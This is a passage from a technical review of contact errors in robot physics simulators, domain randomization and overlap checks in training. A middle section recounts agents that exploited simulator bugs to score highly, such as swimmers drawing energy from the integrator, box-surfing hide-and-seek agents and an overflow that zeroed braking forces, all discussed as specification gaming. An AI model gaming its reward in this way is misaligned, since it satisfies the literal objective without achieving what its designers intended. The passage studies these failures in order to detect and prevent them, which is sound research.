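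The third cause is a contact solver that reaches its iteration limit before the contact forces converge. Le Lidec and colleagues tested several solvers on a 1,000 kg cube stacked on a one-gram cube. The methods that treat contacts one at a time had not converged after 10,000 iterations and produced unrealistic motion, while methods that solve for all contacts together performed well.

Accuracy improved as the two masses became closer to equal, so randomizing mass varies this error, but only within limits. If both masses vary independently between 0.5 and 1.5 times their nominal values, their ratio changes by at most a factor of three in either direction. A robot link that is nominally 30 times heavier than the object it holds therefore remains at least 10 times heavier.

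Simplified collision shapes cause a different error. The visible bodies can pass through each other while the simpler shapes used for contact stay apart, so the engine registers no overlap. Randomizing an object's size does not open a cavity that its convex hull has filled, because the hull scales with the object. The engine also has to choose where contact forces act and in which directions. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for doing this, none of which was right in every test case, and point out that a better contact solver cannot repair such errors.

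Abuelsamen found no paper that measured whether motion between updates, compliance or an unfinished solve contributes most to the overlap in a robot's grasp. A developer who finds overlap in a rollout therefore cannot assume that changing any one setting will remove it.

### Contact models and the laws they break

Even a perfect solver gives wrong forces if its equations are wrong. Three laws describe contact between rigid bodies. The Signorini condition states that bodies can only push each other, and only while they touch. Coulomb's law limits friction to the friction coefficient μ times the normal force, which presses the surfaces together. The maximum dissipation principle states that friction acts opposite to the direction of sliding.

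Together these laws form a nonconvex problem, for which nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to be fast. Engines therefore simplify it. Le Lidec and colleagues sort the common contact models by which laws survive:

| Contact model | Laws it keeps | Engines that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | Signorini | Bullet, ODE, DART, PhysX |
| Cone complementarity (convex) | Coulomb, maximum dissipation | MuJoCo, Drake |
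| RaiSim's model | Signorini, Coulomb | RaiSim |
| Nonlinear complementarity | All three | Mostly research solvers |

The linear model replaces the circular limit on friction with a square one. In the version Le Lidec and colleagues describe, friction can reach μ times the normal force along each of two axes separately, so along the diagonal it can reach √2 times the correct limit, or 41% too much. They showed the resulting bias by sliding a cube along one axis of a plane, where it drifted sideways.

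Randomizing the friction coefficient scales the square friction limit without changing its shape. With friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times the true value, the limit along the diagonal is between 0.99 and 1.84 times the true limit. A policy that learned to rely on friction along the diagonal would therefore almost never train with a limit below the true one, even though the range includes coefficients well below the true value. Replacing the square with a polygon with more sides reduces the error but requires more computation.

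### Force at a distance

The convex model used by MuJoCo and Drake drops one term from the exact equations. For a sliding contact, Beker and colleagues show that this changes the condition on the separation speed from zero to

separation speed = μ × sliding speed

A body that slides is thus forced away from the surface, while the surface continues to push it. It ends up gliding above the surface at a height of

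gap = h × μ × sliding speed

With a friction coefficient of 0.8, a sliding speed of 0.5 m/s and a timestep of 1/120 of a second, the gap is 3.3 mm. A fingertip that slides fast enough can therefore push an object without touching it. The gap does not depend on mass. Randomizing friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times its nominal value varies the gap from 2.3 to 4.3 mm, but only a frictionless surface would close it.

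Whether a shorter timestep removes the effect depends on how the contact absorbs energy. Abuelsamen quotes the paper on Drake's contact solver as stating that the effect "unfortunately does not go away" as the timestep shrinks. The paper itself, Castro, Permenter and Han (2021), *An Unconstrained Convex Formulation of Compliant Contact*, makes that statement only about compliant contacts. Its general result is that contact force begins at a distance of

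(h + τ) × μ × sliding speed

where τ is the dissipation time, a setting that determines how strongly the contact damps motion. A perfectly rigid contact has τ = 0, so the gap shrinks to nothing along with the timestep. With a fixed τ of 10 milliseconds, the example above keeps 4 mm of the effect however short the timestep becomes. Castro and colleagues recommend making τ about as long as the timestep for contacts that should not bounce, and then the effect does vanish.

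They also argue that the effect matters little for most robots, because a sticking contact has no such error and most sliding is slow. This is a fair description of ordinary grasps and footsteps, but reinforcement learning may produce a policy that slides fast because doing so increases its reward. Le Lidec and colleagues write that the effect's importance for robotics is still debated.

The same simplification distorts the energy of a sliding body. In the basic convex equations, the normal force lifts the body, adding energy exactly as fast as friction removes it. When Le Lidec and colleagues gave a cube a push along a plane, the convex model made it bounce, and its energy clearly differed from the analytical solution. RaiSim's model came closer but removed too little energy, and only the full nonlinear model matched the solution. The error in the convex model's trajectory was proportional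 to the timestep.

In MuJoCo, a gripped object can creep slowly when friction should hold it still, because the solver requires a small amount of contact softness in every direction to make its solution unique. Le Lidec and colleagues describe this added softness as a numerical trick without a physical purpose. Drake derives the softness from physical stiffness and damping, and keeps it much smaller along the surface.

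### Comparing engines on the same task

Erez and colleagues ran identical models in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX. To keep the comparison even, they used only hinge joints, spheres, capsules and a flat floor. They simulated each system in each engine with a timestep of 1/64 of a millisecond and used the result as that engine's reference. Then they restarted the engine from points along the reference with timesteps of up to 32 milliseconds and measured how far the bodies deviated from it over short periods.

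MuJoCo deviated least from its own reference, by orders of magnitude. It was the fastest engine on the robot models but the slowest on a pile of 27 falling capsules. Erez and colleagues state that they develop MuJoCo. Their measure detects only errors that shrink with the timestep, so an engine whose contacts are too soft, or whose friction is too strong along the diagonal, can still match its own reference perfectly.

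The largest differences appeared in a grasping test. A simulated arm and hand with 35 joints held a capsule, with springs keeping the fingers in a fist, and swung it around. Erez and colleagues looked for the longest timestep at which the capsule stayed in the hand. Abuelsamen reports that these timesteps differed by a factor of 500 across four of the engines, from milliseconds with MuJoCo down to tens of microseconds. Erez and colleagues left open whether better tuning would have helped the gaming engines.

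The simulated motion of a walking robot depends much less on the engine. Le Lidec and colleagues rewrote the main contact solvers in one program with shared code for collisions and joints, so that only the treatment of contact differed. They simulated Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, under a controller that repeatedly plans its next movements. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of contact model hardly changed the robot's speed. On bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3, the speeds soon diverged, because the feet slipped and the simplified models are inaccurate when contacts slide. Even the nonlinear model sometimes violated the contact laws there, when its solver ran out of iterations.

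Abuelsamen explains that grasping is harder because a hand touches an object in many places at once, keeps those contacts for a long time, and often holds them close to slipping. The object is also usually much lighter than the hand, which slows down solvers that treat contacts one at a time. With so many contacts, different sets of forces can produce the same motion. In tests by Le Lidec and colleagues, some solvers computed forces that stretched or squeezed a cube at rest. These forces did not change the cube's motion, but they would appear in the readings of simulated touch sensors that a policy uses, and might not appear in those of real sensors.

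A walking robot on flat ground has only a few contacts, which mostly stick rather than slide. Results from walking robots are therefore weak evidence that a physics engine is accurate enough to train a robot hand.

### One framework name, several solvers

These comparisons are between named engines, but an engine's name now identifies its physics less precisely than it did in 2015. Isaac Gym, which 35 of the papers in Abuelsamen's survey use, runs NVIDIA's PhysX engine on a graphics processor. Its developers reproduced the block-turning hand of Andrychowicz and colleagues in under an hour on one graphics processor. The original training took 30 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors. Isaac Gym's successor, Isaac Lab, uses a later version of PhysX that represents hollow shapes differently, so the same hand and cup can touch in different places.

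MuJoCo Warp runs MuJoCo's soft contact model on NVIDIA's graphics processors. It omits one of MuJoCo's solvers and an optional extra pass that reduces creeping. Newton, a newer engine, lets the user choose among several solvers, including MuJoCo Warp and Kamino, which treats contact differently. Isaac Lab already offers Newton with MuJoCo Warp as an alternative to PhysX in one of its robot-hand demonstrations.

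An experiment described only as "trained in Isaac Lab" may therefore involve either friction that is too strong in some directions or force at a distance. Abuelsamen recommends that papers report the solver along with the framework. Settings can also differ within a framework, as in MuJoCo Playground, a collection of training tasks that sets the timestep, number of solver iterations and contact limit separately for each task.

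Switching physics engines may also change less than it seems to. MuJoCo and Drake are different programs, but both use the convex contact model, so force at a distance remains. The following table lists the settings that alter each artifact.

| Artifact | Cause | Effect of randomizing mass and friction | Setting that changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady energy growth | Explicit Euler | Mass changes the rate but never stops the growth | Integrator, timestep |
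| Energy gain in a brief contact | Contact lasts only a few timesteps | Mass changes the size of the gain | Timestep, contact stiffness and damping |
| Overlap on impact | Motion between two updates | None | Timestep |
| Bodies thrown apart | Correction of an existing overlap | None on the separation speed | Strength of the correction |
| Overlap under load | Chosen softness of the contact | Little or none for an object on the ground in MuJoCo | Contact stiffness |
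| Overlap from unfinished solving | Iteration limit | Mass ratios change its size | Iteration limit, type of solver |
| Blocked cavities and hidden overlap | Simplified collision shapes | None | More detailed collision shapes |
| Friction too strong along diagonals | Square friction limit | None on the ratio between directions | More sides, or a round limit |
| Force at a distance | Convex contact model | Friction changes the gap in proportion | Timestep and dissipation time, or another contact model |
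| Creep in a firm grip | Softness added along the surface | Does not remove it | Amount of added softness |

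## Case reports of exploited simulators and their relation to specification gaming

Developers have found several such artifacts by accident, when a simulated agent did something that no real body could do. The oldest reports come from artificial evolution, the method Jakobi used. This method keeps the highest-scoring candidates of each generation and makes altered copies of them.

### Swimmers that drew energy from the integrator

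In 1994, Karl Sims published work on virtual creatures built from connected blocks, whose bodies and control networks evolved together to swim, walk or jump. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from the researchers involved, reports that some early swimmers exploited errors in the simulator. Its simple Euler integrator worked well for ordinary motion but accumulated errors in fast motion. By twitching small body parts very quickly, these creatures gained enough energy from the errors to move through the water at unrealistic speeds.

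Sims's creatures gained the most energy by twitching fast, because the integrator was least accurate for fast motion. A weight on a spring is a simpler example. Under explicit Euler, its percentage energy gain per step is 25 times as large when it oscillates five times as fast.

The jumping creatures exploited a different error. If the corners of two of a creature's own body parts touched in a certain way, the collision code threw the whole creature into the air.

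Sims fixed both problems in the simulator. The published version estimated its integration error and adjusted the timestep accordingly, shortening it further when bodies overlapped beyond a tolerance. It also discarded creatures whose parts still overlapped after a short attempt to push them apart. The creatures then evolved to paddle, crawl and hop without violating the laws of physics. Sims concluded that evolving creatures will find any bug that leaks energy, even rounding errors. All the creatures had evolved under the same physics, so the case does not test randomization.

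### A body shape that lengthened the timestep

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used a rule of thumb that bodies with more cells were less stable and needed a shorter timestep. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution then produced bodies with only a few cells. Because these bodies had a long timestep, their lowest cells sank into the ground between updates. The engine pushed the cells out again, and the energy from these corrections made the robots vibrate across the floor.

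The peg example assumed that the developers' random draws determine the share of instances with the artifact. Here the artifact depended on the candidate's body, so evolution could raise that share by making bodies smaller. A policy with a fixed body may also raise it, for instance by moving fast enough to cause deep overlaps. Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the rule for the timestep.

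### Braking an aircraft with a force of zero

In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums that hold the cable back. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

The perfect scores made Feldt suspicious, and when he found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he checked the simulator. The evolved programs produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero. The simulator treated this as no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and gave a perfect score. On a real carrier, the same commands would apply an enormous force. Simulating heavier aircraft did not prevent the error, because the same arithmetic computed the force on all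 of them.

In another case that Lehman and colleagues collected, varying the surroundings did not prevent the exploit. Players of the video game NERO train robots by placing walls around them, wherever they like. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the game's engine. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots walked around the walls instead.

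### Hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes

The best-known case from reinforcement learning is hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents in the MuJoCo engine. Hiders earned +1 while all of them stayed out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. The agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and the hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare.

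After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area first. After 380 million games in all, seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. The team had expected no further strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps.

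The simulated agents could stand on a box, grip it and move it along with them. They moved by applying a force to their own bodies, with nothing pushing back, whether or not they stood on the ground. A person cannot move a box this way, because every forward push on the box pushes the person backwards. The artifact came from how the developers had modelled walking, not from the contact solver.

The developers left surfing in the game, and the hiders eventually learned to lock all the boxes as well. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that this happened at 458 million games and quotes Baker saying the team was "definitely surprised" by the surfing. Surfing was hard to detect from the metrics recorded during training. Box movement rose only slightly when it began, and Baker and colleagues note that a team's reward need not change when it discovers a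 new skill.

Other exploits involved contacts between objects. According to Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*, hiders permanently removed ramps by pushing them through walls at a certain angle. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Both exploits resemble artifacts from the numerical analysis, in which bodies overlap on impact and the correction throws them apart, but neither account identifies the cause. Baker and colleagues mention such cases only briefly, as agents exploiting inaccuracies of the physics simulation. OpenAI's own summary of the project, *Emergent tool use*, describes unintended exploits of the environment or the physics engine as quite common.

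All this happened in a heavily randomized environment. Baker and colleagues varied the number of agents, the number and shape of the boxes, all starting positions, and the layout of walls and rooms. Their list contains no masses, friction coefficients or solver settings. They also trained with less randomization, keeping the batch size the same:

| Walls | Other features | Strategies that emerged |
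|---|---|---|
| Random | Teams, boxes and positions all random | 6, including surfing |
| Random | One agent per team, seven boxes of fixed shape | 6, including surfing |
| None | Teams, boxes and positions all random | 4 |
| None | One agent per team, boxes random or fixed | 2 |

Surfing appeared only in the more varied environments. Baker and colleagues explain that variety helps agents discover tool use. It evidently also helped them find this exploit, which was available in every layout.

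### How far case reports go as evidence

These cases show that exploits occur and that they can involve very different parts of a simulator: the integrator, the collision code, the choice of timestep, the way numbers are stored, and the model of how an agent moves.

Case reports don't show how often agents exploit simulators. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the projects in which nothing odd occurred. Most researchers who find an exploit fix the bug and publish nothing about it. Published cases are therefore fewer than real ones, and more spectacular. People notice a robot that walks up a wall, but a policy that gains 5% because the simulator lets the gripper and object overlap slightly too much looks like a good policy.

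The cases are also a poor test of domain randomization as roboticists use it. The hide-and-seek environment varied in many ways, but its physics did not, and Sims and Cheney did not try to randomize dynamics when they evolved their creatures. A fair test would train the same task with and without randomized dynamics and measure how much each policy relies on a known artifact. No one tested these behaviours on a real machine either, as researchers later did with navigation agents that slid along walls in the Habitat simulator.

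Two stories in the collection use randomization as a fix, although neither concerns physics. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The program always alternated food and poison, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and reversed their last response. Presenting the objects in random order easily solved the problem, because the trick depended on the alternation.

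Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. The system therefore tested each mutant in isolation and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution that the organisms encountered outside the test. This helped, but organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them passed the test and replicated faster afterwards. Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent outside the test.

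### Specification gaming

In the 2020 DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and part of its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm turned the red brick upside down, which raised that face without stacking the bricks.

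Nothing was wrong with the simulated physics in that case, since a real arm could flip a real brick and collect the same reward. But Krakovna and colleagues also count exploits of simulator bugs as specification gaming. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. By 2020 they had collected about 60 cases of specification gaming from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions, so their list has the same selection problem as the anecdotes about evolution.

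A solution can be surprising without being specification gaming. One team in Lehman and colleagues' collection asked for the fastest gait of a six-legged robot at every possible level of foot contact, including none, although they thought walking without foot contact was impossible. The simulated robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait met the request and does not depend on errors in the simulated physics.

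### Is a simulator exploit specification gaming or a modelling error?

Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" to cover both the reward and the choice of training environment. Under this definition, a simulator that lets legs slide without friction or a peg pass through a wall specifies the wrong task, and an agent can meet the specification without doing what the designer wanted. They attribute the problem to "a failure of abstraction", meaning that the designer assumed something false about the world, often without noticing. A system that directs road traffic could fail in the same way if its designers assumed that the routing software had no security holes. In the comments on *Specification gaming* at the forum LessWrong, Krakovna adds that even a reward that captured the task perfectly would depend on correct assumptions about the environment. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification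 in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also lists simulated robots that use bugs to move in impossible ways as examples of specification gaming.

Roboticists more often describe the same behaviour as a modelling error. Muratore and colleagues discuss the hide-and-seek agents as an example of the reality gap, in which learners overfit to features the real world does not have. They find such exploitation interesting in simulation-only studies but highly undesirable in work meant for robots. On this view, there is nothing wrong with rewarding the depth of a peg in its hole, because in a world with solid walls the agent can earn that reward only by inserting the peg.

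The disagreement becomes clearer with one more term in the equation for the simulated return. Let U(θ) be how well a policy does what its designer wants, and let G(θ) be the error in the reward under true physics. The real return is then R(θ) = U(θ) + G(θ), and the average return over all simulator instances is

J(θ) = U(θ) + G(θ) + S(θ)

where S(θ) is still the error that comes from the simulator. The flipped Lego brick has a large G, and the peg that passes through a wall has a large S. In Krakovna and colleagues' broad sense, a policy games the specification if it scores well through either term. Someone who treats simulator exploits as modelling errors would reserve the word for G.

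Training uses only the total reward, so it does not distinguish errors in the reward function from errors in the simulator. This is the best argument for a broad definition of specification gaming that includes both. A stronger optimizer will find larger errors of both kinds, and a developer who checks only the reward function will miss those in the simulator.

Whether an exploit counts as a specification problem or a robustness problem also depends on where success is measured. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments, each with a performance function that the agent cannot see. The paper calls a problem one of specification if this function differs from the reward, and one of robustness if the two agree but the agent still does badly. In the peg simulator, the arm earns full reward without inserting the peg properly, so the two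 measures differ and the problem is one of specification. When the same policy runs on the workbench, the peg jams and both measures are low, which makes it a robustness problem.

In some cases, G and S cannot be separated. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each arrangement with a trusted model of the forces between atoms. The best-scoring arrangement placed all the atoms at the same point in space. Because the physics model was also the reward, G and S are the same error here. Lehman and colleagues classify this case under misspecified fitness functions (fitness is the evolutionary term for the score) and Sims's swimmers under "unintended debugging", although both exploited faulty physics.

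### Whether to repair the reward or the simulator

For a developer, the useful question is whether the behaviour would still earn its reward under true physics. If it would, better physics will not stop it. If it would not, the reward may be fine and the simulator needs work. The reported repairs mostly follow this pattern, with mixed success:

| Case | Possible under true physics? | Repair | Result |
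|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's walkers, which grew tall and fell over to gain speed | Yes | Let each body settle before scoring starts | Falling over no longer earned a high score |
| Krcah's jumpers, which grew into tall towers | Yes | New definition of jump height | A new cheat |
| Sims's swimmers and jumpers | No | Better physics | Realistic movement |
| Cheney's soft robots | No | More damping, new timestep rule, larger bodies | More realistic movement |
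| NERO's wall-climbing robots | No | Loophole in the engine closed | Robots walked around walls |
| Carbon atoms at a single point | No | Energy model patched | Another physical law broken |

Sims's walkers are a partial exception because the scoring formula stayed the same. The program first ran each creature without friction or muscle force until its body stopped sinking, then measured its speed.

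A developer who finds a simulator exploit may prefer to leave the engine unchanged and subtract a penalty from the reward, like the one for overlap in NVIDIA's assembly benchmark. Penalties are quick to add, whereas a shorter timestep slows all of training. However, a penalty applies only to what it measures.

In the peg example, correct insertion earns a reward of 1 and pressing the peg through the wall earns 1.5. Suppose the arm can also jam the peg into the rim, so that the engine shoots it into the hole when correcting the overlap, and that this earns 1.2. If the developer adds a penalty of 1 for passing through the wall, that method earns only 0.5, and training settles on jamming the peg into the rim, which still earns more than correct insertion. The simulated score drops only from 1.5 to 1.2. The developer could penalize all overlap, but correct insertion also involves light contact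 and a little overlap, so a heavy penalty would make the policy avoid touching the hole at all. If the penalty applies only above a threshold, a policy can learn to keep the overlap just below it.

A shorter timestep might weaken both exploits, even if the developer had never thought of the rim, because both need deep overlap. This is the main reason to prefer repairing the simulator, but it doesn't apply if the repair is a narrow patch. Punch's physicists changed their energy model to forbid atoms from sharing a point, but they gave up the collaboration after the next search found another edge case.

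Penalties suit behaviour that is physically possible but unwanted. Baker and colleagues took 10 points from agents that strayed too far outside the play area. Packt Hub reports that without such a penalty, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly. But a penalty can leave the main strategy intact. In another game, where hiders had to protect food, they learned to push the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move and wall them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues tried several penalties for hiders who came close to the walls, but the hiders still trapped the seekers in every version. The penalties changed only details, such as whether one hider stayed inside the trap.

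Scores can rise after a repair even when the repair has failed. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well by being tall and standing still, so Krcah instead scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, but when Krcah watched the creatures, he saw long poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air without jumping.

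## Controlled experiments in simulation: measuring overlap and changing the engine

Krcah found the toppling poles by watching them, but nobody can watch millions of training runs, and small errors are hard to see. A program can measure a known artifact in every run, and researchers can then train agents on the same task with and without a countermeasure. Overlap between solid bodies suits these experiments because a program can compute it from the shapes and positions the simulator already stores.

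### Using overlap to train peg insertion

*IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated robot arm in Isaac Gym on a task much like the peg example. The arm had to put round and rectangular pegs, 8 to 16 mm across, into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. With standard training methods, it succeeded only about 12% of the time. The team added a reward based on the distance between the peg's surface and its target position, a schedule that gradually made the task harder, and a check on overlap. The check was needed because agents can exploit inaccurately simulated collisions, and fast simulation of such tight contacts always produces some overlap.

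They call the check a simulation-aware policy update. For each run, it measures overlap as follows:

1. Choose 1,000 points on the surface of the peg and inside it.
2. Use the positions and orientations of the two parts to place these points relative to the socket, the part with the hole.
3. Find the nearest point on the socket's surface for each of them.
4. If a point of the peg lies inside the socket's material, record its distance from that surface.
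5. Keep the largest distance as the overlap for the run.

The result cannot be larger than the true overlap, but it can be smaller because the deepest part of the peg may lie between the chosen points.

The training program uses this number in two ways. A filter leaves a run out of the policy update if its overlap exceeds 1 mm. A weight multiplies the return of a run by

1 − tanh(d / s)

where d is the overlap and s is a fixed scale. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so a run without overlap keeps its whole return and a run with deep overlap keeps almost none. With a scale of 1 mm, for example, an overlap of 0.1 mm would leave 90% of the return, 0.5 mm would leave 54%, and 1 mm would leave 24%.

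Tang and colleagues trained policies with neither measure, with only the filter, with only the weight, and with both. They tested each version in simulation with five random seeds and 1,000 attempts per seed, and calculated success rates under several limits on overlap, from 0.5 mm to no limit. With both measures, the success rate was between 84.9% and 87.6% under every limit. The other three versions stayed below 40% both under the 0.5 mm limit and with no limit.

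A policy that pushed the peg through the wall, as in the earlier example, would have a high success rate with no limit on overlap and a low one under a strict limit. The policies trained without the check had low rates in both cases, so overlap seems to have been more of a trap than a way to score highly. Training may have settled on overlapping because a peg stuck in the socket wall is already close to its target and collects part of the distance reward. A developer would notice such a trap from the low success rate in simulation, but a successful exploit is harder to spot because its success rate is high.

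The experiment does not show why the filter and the weight work only together. The filter may be too weak alone because leaving out a run removes the encouragement to repeat its actions but does not discourage them. The filter also treats an overlap of 0.9 mm, which is more than the clearance, the same as no overlap.

The team used the same measure of overlap for training and testing. Abuelsamen warns against this because a policy can learn to score well on the measure without having the property it is meant to capture. The warning matters less here because the improvement was just as clear when the team counted every success, regardless of overlap.

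The results provide little evidence about domain randomization. Tang and colleagues randomized the starting positions of the gripper and the parts and added noise to the policy's observations, but they deliberately left the dynamics fixed because they already knew the robot's properties well. Randomizing mass and friction would probably not have helped much, because the overlap from motion between two updates depends on neither. The complete system later succeeded in 83 to 99% of attempts on a real arm, over 600 trials, but those figures reflect all its methods together, not the check alone.

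### Overlap that makes a grasp look better

Overlap can produce false successes in grasping. *Dexonomy* (2025), which presents a method for generating robot grasps, tests each grasp in MuJoCo by applying six forces to a 100-gram object. The grasp passes if the object stays within 5 cm and 15 degrees of where it started. However, it fails if the hand and the object overlap by more than 1 cm, because such an overlap can disrupt the simulation and keep the object from moving even when the hand isn't holding it properly.

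Abuelsamen quotes a similar observation from D-Grasp's developers, whose method trains a policy to reproduce given grasps. If the given grasp overlaps the object deeply, the object can get stuck inside the simulated hand and not fall, which raises the success rate. The developers therefore advise against interpreting a success rate without other measurements.

### The same task with and without overlap

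Another way to study overlap is to train in a simulator that does not allow it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) built such a simulator, Midas, and compared it with Bullet. Midas adds an energy that rises steeply as two surfaces get close, and at each timestep it searches for positions that minimize the total energy. It checks for collisions along the whole path of every move in this search, so bodies cannot jump through each other.

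In both simulators, a gripper had to lower a cylinder with a radius of 35 mm into a container with an inner radius of 40 mm, starting from a random position above it. The policy observed the position of the cylinder and controlled the gripper's velocity. It earned reward for moving the cylinder down inside the container and a bonus for reaching the target depth. The bonus fell from 200 points for an immediate finish to 100 at the time limit. As in the peg example, the reward depended on depth and did not penalize overlap.

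After about 20 rounds of training, the success rate was above 90% in Midas and about 75% in Bullet. After 30 rounds, Chen and colleagues ran 200 tests of the trained agent and recorded where each successfully inserted cylinder ended up. An upright cylinder fits between the walls only if its centre is within 5 mm of the container's centre. All the inserted cylinders in Midas met this condition, but 95% of those in Bullet did not, so their positions were physically impossible.

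This is closer to the peg example than the results of Tang and colleagues are, because the policy succeeded often and nearly all its successes were false. The time bonus may have contributed, because if the wall gives way, a policy can finish sooner by moving straight down than by centring the cylinder first.

Bullet also made correct insertion difficult because it kept a 1 mm margin around objects, which Chen and colleagues could not adjust. In Bullet, a gripper could slide a 5 mm beam into a 10 mm notch, but not a 9 or 9.9 mm beam. In Midas, it could insert all three. An engine can thus block correct insertion into a narrow gap while allowing objects to overlap elsewhere, and both errors favour the exploit.

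But the exploit did not work for every size of cylinder. Chen and colleagues increased the cylinder's radius to 39 mm, which left a gap of only 1 mm, and trained for 20 rounds. The policy in Midas succeeded in 85 of 100 tests, while the policy in Bullet succeeded in only 2. The Bullet policy could neither fit the larger cylinder into the gap nor reliably push it through the wall.

Chen and colleagues tested each policy only in the simulator where it was trained. Running the Bullet policy in Midas would have shown whether it could still insert the cylinder when the wall was solid. They also changed the whole engine at once, so their comparison does not identify which part of Bullet caused the overlap. For example, if Bullet's collision shape for the hollow container differed from the visible shape, a cylinder could overlap the visible wall without any contact in the engine. The starting positions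 were random, but the description of the experiment does not mention randomized masses or friction.

### Training in several engines at once

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains each policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, on simulated robots that run in different engines at the same time. This varies the engine itself, as Jakobi's rule would require. The system matches friction, motor settings, timesteps and other properties between the engines as closely as possible, so that the remaining differences come mainly from the engines' own methods.

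The policies learned to imitate 14 recorded motions. A run failed if the average position error of the robot's body exceeded 0.5 m at any moment. Lei and colleagues trained in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis, separately and in combination, and then ran the policies in MuJoCo, which they had not used for training. This is a sim-to-sim test, which runs a policy in a different engine from the one that trained it. The table gives the share of successful runs:

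| Training engines | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 0.043 | 0.721 | 0.121 |
| Isaac Gym | 1.000 | 0.321 | 0.500 |
| Isaac Sim | 0.143 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| All three | 0.929 | 1.000 | 0.564 |

A policy trained in one engine usually did much worse in another, even with the same robot, task and intended physical parameters. The policy trained in Isaac Sim succeeded in only 14% of runs in Isaac Gym, even though both simulators use versions of NVIDIA's PhysX.

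The three-engine policy had a success rate of 0.564 in MuJoCo, only 6.4 percentage points above the best single-engine policy, which used Isaac Gym and reached 0.500. Lei and colleagues emphasize the larger increase from 0.036 with Isaac Sim alone. Every rate in the table is consistent with 140 runs, ten for each motion. If there were 140, the three-engine policy succeeded 79 times and the Isaac Gym policy 70 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding an engine did not always help, since the combination of Isaac Sim and Genesis did slightly worse in MuJoCo than Genesis alone. In Isaac Gym, however, the same combination did much better than either of its engines alone.

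The engines have to run together during training. When Lei and colleagues instead trained policies in one engine after another, success in unfamiliar engines improved by at most about five percentage points, and it fell in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. They attribute some of the poor results to forgetting. Each stage maximizes the return in its own engine, so nothing stops the policy from losing what it learned in earlier ones. Parallel training takes little more time than using the slowest engine alone. One training round took 5.0 seconds with all three engines, 4.7 seconds with only Genesis, and 2.1 seconds with only Isaac Gym.

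### Randomized parameters compared with several engines

The most relevant result for domain randomization is a smaller test with a single motion, named Kobe. Lei and colleagues trained some policies in one engine with randomized physical parameters and others in several engines, and ran them all in MuJoCo:

| Training | Success in MuJoCo | Average position error |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym with randomized parameters | 0.10 | 296 mm |
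| Isaac Sim with randomized parameters | 0.10 | 273 mm |
| Isaac Sim and Isaac Gym | 0.10 | 178 mm |
| Isaac Sim, Isaac Gym and Genesis | 1.00 | 199 mm |

Randomizing parameters did not prepare the policies for the change of engine, as the theory would predict if the policies depended on something their engine did whatever the parameters. But training in both Isaac Sim and Isaac Gym also reached only 0.10, so using more than one engine was not enough. Success rose only when Genesis was added to the other two. Training in Genesis alone might have been enough for this motion, but the comparison does not include that case.

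The comparison also omits the single-engine policies without randomized parameters, so it doesn't show what effect randomization had. The result is suggestive at best, because it covers only one motion and the rates are consistent with just ten runs per policy.

None of these tests checked for exploits. Lei and colleagues measured how closely the robot followed its motion, but did not check for overlap or for energy with no physical source. A humanoid policy can fail in a new engine because the robot's feet had been gaining energy from false contacts, or because the policy had learned to balance with slightly different friction. The table would show a low success rate in either case.

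### Testing the multi-engine theorem

Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that training on a mixture of engines leaves a smaller gap to reality than any single engine. They define the gap G(i) of engine i as the largest difference, over all policies, between a policy's return in that engine and its return in reality. They first show that

G(i) ≤ C · Δ(i)

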